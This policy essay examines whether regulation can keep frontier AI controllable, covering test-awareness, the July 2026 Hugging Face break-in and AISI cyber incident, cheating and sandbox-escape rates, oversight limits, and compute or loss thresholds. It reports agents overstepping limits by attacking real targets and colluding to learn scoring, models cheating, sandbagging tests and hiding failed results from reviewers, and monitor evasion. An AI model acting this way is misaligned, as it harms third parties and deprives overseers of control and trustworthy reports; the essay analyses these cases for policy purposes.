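One reason obeying the rules might not keep AI under control is that most of them govern a developer's conduct. A company that runs the required tests and files the required reports has complied, whatever its model does later. A duty to achieve a result is stricter. If the law requires operators to be able to shut a system down, a company that loses control has broken the law. But a company can meet that duty only if somebody knows how to build a system that operators can shut down, and can tell in advance that they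 have succeeded.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They added that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

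The lack of a guarantee is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either. The lack of evidence about more capable systems is more worrying, since the rules are mainly for those systems. The directors also pointed out that AI is doing more of the development of AI. By Anthropic's count, AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

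Regulators can't simply order companies to follow best practice, because much of it doesn't exist yet. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reported that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. The institute and companies are still working out what should replace them.

### What a passed test can show

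A safety test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. Faisal gives 85% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

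A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter if models recognise tests. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave if nobody were watching. If a test exposes 90% of those models, only about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. But if most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it exposes only 10% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 10% before testing. Every developer could obey a rule requiring models to pass this test, and 90% of the dangerous models could still be released.

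The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently when it suspected a test. A model that suspected a test all the time, even while working for a customer, might behave equally well everywhere. Tests lose their value when a model can tell a test from real work.

There is some evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, showed that the model was "adept at distinguishing evaluations from real deployment" and not always open about it. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) adds that one outside organisation doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend.

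In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher is more pessimistic and expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new about how models would act if people couldn't constrain them. The researcher therefore thinks that slowing development won't limit the long-term risk enough. This goes too far, because a developer still learns something important when a model misbehaves even though it may be under observation. A model's awareness that it may be being tested mainly weakens the evidence from tests it passes, but developers need that evidence to get permission to release the model.

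Developers can also monitor models after release and block harmful actions as they happen. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. The institute warned in May that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. It has since found that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than it expected. A duty to monitor may therefore protect people less with each new generation of models, even if companies put the same effort into it.

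### What went wrong in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of test that most proposed rules would require. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

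That motive fits how reinforcement learning works, since information about scoring helps an agent earn rewards. The break-in led to a lawsuit and later to pauses in OpenAI's training. But people did stop the agents, so the loss of control was serious but not permanent.

A government tester had a similar accident in the same month, so commercial haste can't be the whole explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment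 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Testing can therefore create some of the danger it is meant to measure. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off some of its safety filters to find out how much damage it could do. A law requiring every developer to run such tests would create more of these situations, so it would also need to set standards for containing the models.

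Such standards would probably help. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and had resumed most of its work by October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. These are ordinary precautions that a law could require, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

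The institute's researchers recreated the evaluation with simulated targets to examine a possible defence of Mythos 5, that it thought the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned this way, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

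The incidents also show that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement of the institute's first survey of frontier AI, stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. A safety case written in June would presumably have used the "very low" rating.

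### Whether care changes behaviour

The best evidence that rules could work is that some models behave far better than others. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported the results. The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on tasks and publishes the rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). The third comparison below combines the institute's incident report with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which attributes nine of the incidents to the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

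| Test | What the testers counted | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | 39% (Mythos 5) |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| AI Security Institute's cyber challenge | Runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 in 79 (all other models) | 9 in 43 (Mythos 5) |

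The last row assumes that Anthropic's 43 runs are among the institute's 122. It covers only one challenge, so the ranking might differ on another.

Differences this large suggest that capable models do not inevitably behave badly. Mythos 5.2 is newer than Mythos 5, yet it reached outside the sandbox about a thirteenth as often. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. If a shared rule could bring Grok 4.7 down to Fable 5.2's rate, more than nine-tenths of its cheating would disappear. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that safeguards against misuse also varied between companies, and that they were getting better but people could still get around all of them in some way.

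None of these tests isolates the effect of care, however, because the models differ in size, age and ability as well as in how their developers trained them. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that the lower tendency to escape appeared in controlled tests. Help Net Security adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

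Each test also covers only one kind of behaviour. The 3.1% figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 would escape from a properly secured sandbox, and an agent that never cheats might still resist being shut down. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but Faisal reports that the institute found the model hiding failed results from reviewers.

Even the best rates are high for systems that work at this scale. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. Most of these failures might be trivial, but a regulator worried about disasters would want a far lower rate for serious ones, and low rates are hard to demonstrate. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it passes all n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a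 million, a tester would therefore need about three million runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it suspects a test.

### Whether a person in the loop helps

Many rules require a person to oversee what an AI system does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies of this kind. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some stressed that officials were free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

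Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias) and are poor at telling when it is wrong. When they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The policies can then cause harm themselves, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who supervises it, and blame that official when the system fails.

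The studies behind this conclusion mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Overseeing AI agents is harder in at least one way, because there is much more to check. If 1,200 agents each took one important step a minute, and a reviewer needed 30 seconds to check each step, keeping up would take 600 people working without a break.

Many companies already use AI for some of the checking, but the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra gives reason for caution here too. Faisal reports that the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

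Green's criticism is less damaging to oversight in which people can halt the whole system but don't approve each step. The institute contained its July incident because its security team noticed unusual traffic, although no one was reviewing each of the agents' decisions. But by then the agents had already acted against real people. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

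Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. Applied to frontier AI, this would mean testing the overseers as well as the model, rather than only requiring a person to be present. Testers could, for example, plant faults and count how many the overseers catch.

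### The argument that control is impossible

Some critics think that no rule could be sufficient, because controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They base it on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

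In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, in every case, whether a program will halt or run forever on a given input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if the result is "halts" and halts if the result is "runs forever". H would therefore be wrong about D when D is given its own text, so H can't exist.

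Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a program that would check whether other programs are harmful. For any harmless program T and any input, one can build a new program that runs T on that input and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts on that input. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Since a superintelligence could in principle run any program, they conclude that nobody could build a perfect method of containing it.

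The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program, but it's still possible to be right about a particular program. For example, despite Turing's theorem, anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then stops will halt.

A regulator can also manage without a checker that always gives an answer, by refusing to approve any system whose developer can't prove that it is safe. This would reject some safe systems, but it need not accept a dangerous one. Developers could respond by building systems that are easier to analyse. Programmers of safety-critical software already do something similar when they set a fixed limit on how many times a loop can repeat, which ensures that it ends.

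Real computers are also more limited than the idealised machines in Turing's proof. A developer can stop an AI system after a set number of steps without predicting what it would have done next. And because a real computer's memory is finite, the halting problem is solvable for it in principle. In practice, even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far too many to check.

The serious obstacles to proving a frontier model safe are practical. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything people care about, and nobody knows how to derive a model's behaviour in the world from its weights. A cut-off also cannot prevent harm that the system causes before being cut off.

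A related argument, published in Scientific American, doesn't depend on the halting problem: a model can face a practically infinite number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers can't fly an aircraft in every possible wind either, but they can trust it in untested conditions because they understand the physics that connects those conditions to the ones they have tested. AI researchers lack a comparable theory, though this gap may be temporary.

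Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also consider hard guarantees practically impossible, but they conclude that rules should govern how people use AI and the consequences of that use. This is reasonable for a system like the one they built, which estimates the value of shares, because its owner can correct an error or pay for it, but it is much less reassuring for a system that nobody can stop.

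### What result would settle the question

Developers lack evidence that they can predict how their models will behave in real use. Safety cases could supply it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers usually prepare a safety case by deciding which parts of the world belong to the system, specifying the conditions in which it will operate, and collecting evidence that the risk of harm in those conditions is acceptable. They begin at the start of development and continue until the system goes out of service.

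Long doubts that this method works yet for highly capable AI, because attempts to apply it soon run into unsolved scientific problems. One difficulty is specifying the operating conditions. An engineer can list the temperatures and loads a lift will face, but a general-purpose agent may work on almost anything, for almost anyone.

A better safety case would make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Before release, a developer might define a kind of unsanctioned action and predict that a model would take no more than five such actions per million tasks. Independent assessors would then count these actions in real use. If they found 50 per million, the safety case would have failed, even if none of the actions did any damage. If predictions like this held for several generations of models from several developers, that would be good reason to think that obeying the rules keeps similar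 models under control. Repeated failures would show that models can be certified under the rules even when nobody understands them well enough.

The same records could help to resolve the disagreement over Mythos 5's successors. If better training explains their results, they should also behave better in ordinary work, including when they show no sign of suspecting a test. The improvement should shrink or disappear in ordinary work if it came from awareness of being tested. To check this, assessors would need access to records of real use and methods of detecting misbehaviour that they had tested on planted faults. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes the need for better tools to measure AI safety as urgent.

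Rare disasters are harder to study this way, because nobody can wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, wants the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Assessors can test each layer separately and record near misses, though the layers may not fail independently.

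MIRI's objection would still apply after years of accurate predictions, because all of them would have been about models that people could still stop. Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting a safety case only for a model slightly more capable than those with a good record. To do that, they would need a reliable way to measure how much more capable a new model is, preferably before its developer finishes training it.

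## What a limit should measure

A strict rule has to state when it applies. If a law required developers to stop "before a model becomes dangerous", each developer would have to judge when that was, and most would judge in their own favour. A measurable trigger settles much of the question of when to stop in advance, provided the measurement rises with the danger.

California's frontier law provides three criteria for a good trigger. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials reviewing the definition of a frontier model must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how easily they can work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger should also be hard to game and track danger, and none of the four main candidates meets all five criteria.

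| Measure | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Tracks danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chips and running time | Fairly | Poorly, and less well each year |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, by forecasting it and watching it fall | Only with access to the unfinished model | Partly | Partly, but it misses later training |
| Capability tests | Mostly no | Yes, with access to the model | Not if the model or its developer holds back | Most directly |
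| AI's share of AI research | It describes a company, not a training run | Only from inside the company | No, because definitions are loose | Yes, for recursive self-improvement |

### Training compute

A developer knows its training compute roughly in advance because it has to book the chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about two months.

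California's law and the EU's AI Act both count more than pretraining compute. California includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains. The AI Act counts cumulative training compute, and its recitals include compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's list does not mention.

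Even with this broad counting, California's threshold misses some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had long been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's counting rule therefore doesn't bring these models above the threshold.

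Anthropic is probably still covered. According to the National Law Review, the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10²⁶. Someone replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models exceed that threshold. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below it.

The European threshold covers more models, because the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has said that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶, but not how much less, so some may fall below the European threshold too. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

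McCandlish wants governments to lower the training compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June, and that McCandlish said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would burden only competitors. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definition to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

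Lowering a limit on training compute once won't be enough. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes research from December 2025, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run of C operations t years from now would match the capability of a run of C × 6ᵗ operations today.

MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. In two years, a run of that size would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is above the European threshold. In three years, it would match a run of about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than twice California's threshold.

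To keep capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by six every year. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 2.8 × 10²² in two years. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform that many in about 20 days. A falling cap would therefore eventually apply to equipment that inspectors would struggle to find. The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress, which is why Scher and colleagues combine their cap with limits on research.

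The sixfold figure is an average for frontier models. Small clusters might benefit less, because some algorithmic gains may appear only in large training runs. But in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports a much larger gain at small scale. It says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and stayed well below 10²⁴ FLOP, using half as much compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

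Developers can also improve a model without training it further, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that frontier laws relied largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI. California and the EU count the computation used for reinforcement learning, which answers part of this criticism, but not the computation a model performs while people use it.

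### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of a measure called perplexity.

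OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared metric on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods in AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published OpenAI's figures to support the proposal, although they let competitors see how the company compares with them.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the model that produced the mathematics gave it 47%.

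Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects that models will become more aware of tests and that current auditing methods will work less well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Developers would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

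Developers can forecast loss before a run starts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for a training run of 10²³ FLOP, and that the finished model had a lower loss than predicted. A limit can't rely on forecasts alone, because a model that does better than expected may cross it. But a developer can measure the loss throughout pretraining and stop the run when the loss reaches the limit.

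Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. However, Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

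The most serious is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the evidence, which compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
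| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

The published curves show how long this gap can last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all its progress in that time came from training done after pretraining. Loss then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curves is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small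 amount of text.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the number by altering how they train the model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer trains a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. A limit on loss gives companies an incentive to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of the incentive that benchmarks create.

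Honest measurements are hard to compare too. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set. It could also measure loss per character, so that how a company splits text would no longer matter.

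The third drawback is that a cap would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. This worry is reasonable because the apparent motive for the Hugging Face break-in fits that kind of training. Lorica reports a related concern that companies would spend the wait finding better ways to train.

Larsen and colleagues call progress that has built up unused an "overhang". If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year during a one-year cap, a company that then broke the cap could train as if it had six times as much compute. Someone who stole the research could do the same. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

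They would still welcome a loss limit with an independent referee, because companies could add other limits later. Their case is persuasive as long as companies do add them, since a loss limit alone, adopted in 2023, would have completely missed the arrival of reasoning models.

### Capability tests

Kaplan proposes three measures instead of a single cap on loss: a score for general capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in the companies would verify the results. He also wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others. oaoage notes that Kaplan admits the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial.

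The capability score would come from something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Its method assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In a standard version of such a model, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply scores rise near the benchmark's level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models all score close to zero and much stronger ones close to 100%, so a single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between new models. Epoch AI solved this by fitting about 40 benchmarks and 200 models together. In simulated data, the method could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

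Unlike loss, the index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, but it isn't precise enough to settle close cases. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so that interval spans almost three months of progress. A developer whose model scored just above a limit could plausibly argue that the model was actually below it.

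The scale also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain may not mean the same increase in ability at every level. The index can rank models, but a rule that let each new model score at most five points above the last could still allow some steps that are larger or more dangerous than others.

Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. A regulator or other outsider would also need access to those benchmarks to reproduce the scores.

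A dangerous-capability test comes closer to the purpose of a safety rule because it measures whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, such as break into a secured network or slip a forbidden action past a monitor. Success proves that the model can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

A model may also fail tests deliberately. Suppose a limit applies to any model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model could solve 90%. If it failed one in eight of the tasks it could solve, it would score about 79% and pass as safe. Frontier models already often suspect that they are being tested, so the model would probably recognise the test. A limit on test scores also gives both the model and its developer a reason to keep scores low.

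Evaluators can respond by training a copy of the model to do well on the tasks, which makes ability harder to hide, but they would need more access and time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How much AI research AI does

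If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, regulators could measure how far it has gone. A model with modest scores on public benchmarks might still greatly speed up the design of its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company publish how much of its research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute.

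The share of work that AI performs differs from the resulting speed-up. If AI took over a share a of a project, finished that share instantly and changed nothing else, the project would go 1/(1 − a) times as fast. Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI-led research in August would give a speed-up of at most 1.35, yet METR concluded in November that AI was making the company's progress nearly twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because they cover different months and AI also helps with research that people lead. A legal limit of, say, 50% on AI's share of the work would mean very different things depending on which activities a company counted and whether it counted hours, lines of code or decisions.

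Careful experiments would compare researchers with and without AI, but these are hard to run accurately, and few researchers now work without it. METR had to piece together its estimate from internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Few regulators would want to halt a company based on an estimate like this if the company disputed it.

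Limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities may be easier than measuring automation. It would also address the overhang, because it would slow research as well as training. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety work or product development, so the definition is broad and treats doubtful cases as capability research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would restrict the safety research that a slowdown is meant to make time for.

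### A combined trigger

The weaknesses differ enough that a combination could work better than any single measure. Each would apply at the stage where it is most reliable:

1. Before training, a developer planning to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP registers the run. Regulators lower the line as algorithms improve.
2. During pretraining, an independent assessor measures loss on a shared set of texts, and the developer stops at the agreed limit.
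3. Before anyone uses the model inside the company, assessors test its general capability and its ability to evade monitors.
4. Throughout, embedded evaluators estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If the estimate rises sharply, the other limits become stricter.

A developer would have to stop after crossing any one of the limits on loss, capability or evasion. A rule triggered by a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 145 would have caught GPT-4.5 by its loss and o3 by its score, while letting GPT-4o and o1 through. Setting such numbers for models that don't exist yet is much harder than choosing them afterwards, and a rule with several triggers will also stop some harmless models.

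Compute and loss are useful measures partly because a finished model can't change them by behaving well in a test. But limits based on them would miss a small model that gained dangerous abilities through reinforcement learning and hid them from evaluators. Catching such a model would require better tests or evaluators who monitored the reinforcement learning.

Regulators could test the trigger by publishing the limits in advance and tracking every model that stays below them. If one of those models later turned out to have an ability the limits were supposed to catch, the trigger would have failed, even if nobody had misused the model. Regulators could also pay a skilled team to try to build a dangerous model without crossing any limit. Companies could start with their own records. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably know the compute, loss and test scores of Mythos 5 and of the agents that broke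 into Hugging Face, so they could check whether any proposed limit would have stopped those models before July.

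## Whether rival states would agree and keep to it

A limit on frontier models would do little unless both the United States and China accepted it. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how capable its own companies' models may become. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why they have stopped there and what might lead them to go further.

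### Two games

Many people see the race between states, like the race between AI companies, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If so, both sides will keep racing, even if they understand the problem, unless a penalty or something else changes the payoffs.

The stag hunt, which goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Then waiting for the stag makes sense only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to turn up. Hunters who are that confident in each other have reason to cooperate without the threat of a penalty.

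How dangerous two AI powers think racing is determines which of these games they are playing. In an invented example, two states each choose to race or to hold back. Winning alone is worth 100, shared restraint is worth 60 to each, and coming second is worth 0. A disaster is worth −300 to each, whoever causes it. If a lone racer has a probability p of causing a disaster, racing against a restrained rival is worth 100(1 − p) − 300p, or 100 − 400p. This is less than the 60 from shared restraint when p exceeds 10%, so holding back is then the better response to a restrained rival.

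The table gives a state's payoffs under two beliefs about the risk. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning.

| The state's choice | Low risk, rival holds back | Low risk, rival races | High risk, rival holds back | High risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −15 | 60 | −45 |
| Race | 80 | 15 | 40 | −20 |

"Low risk" means a 5% chance of disaster if one state races and 10% if both do. "High risk" means 15% and 20%.

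The low-risk case is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The high-risk case is a stag hunt, because each state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Against a racing rival, racing scores −20 and holding back scores −45, because a state that drops out alone gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. In this case, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to do the same.

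Evidence of danger can make a state want an agreement without making it trust its rival to keep one. Both governments also have to be convinced of the danger. If one believes low estimates of the risk, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will expect this and race too, even if it believes high ones. Trust matters less when the danger is extreme. If disaster were certain whenever anyone raced, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, a state would do better to hold back as long as there was any chance that its rival would too.

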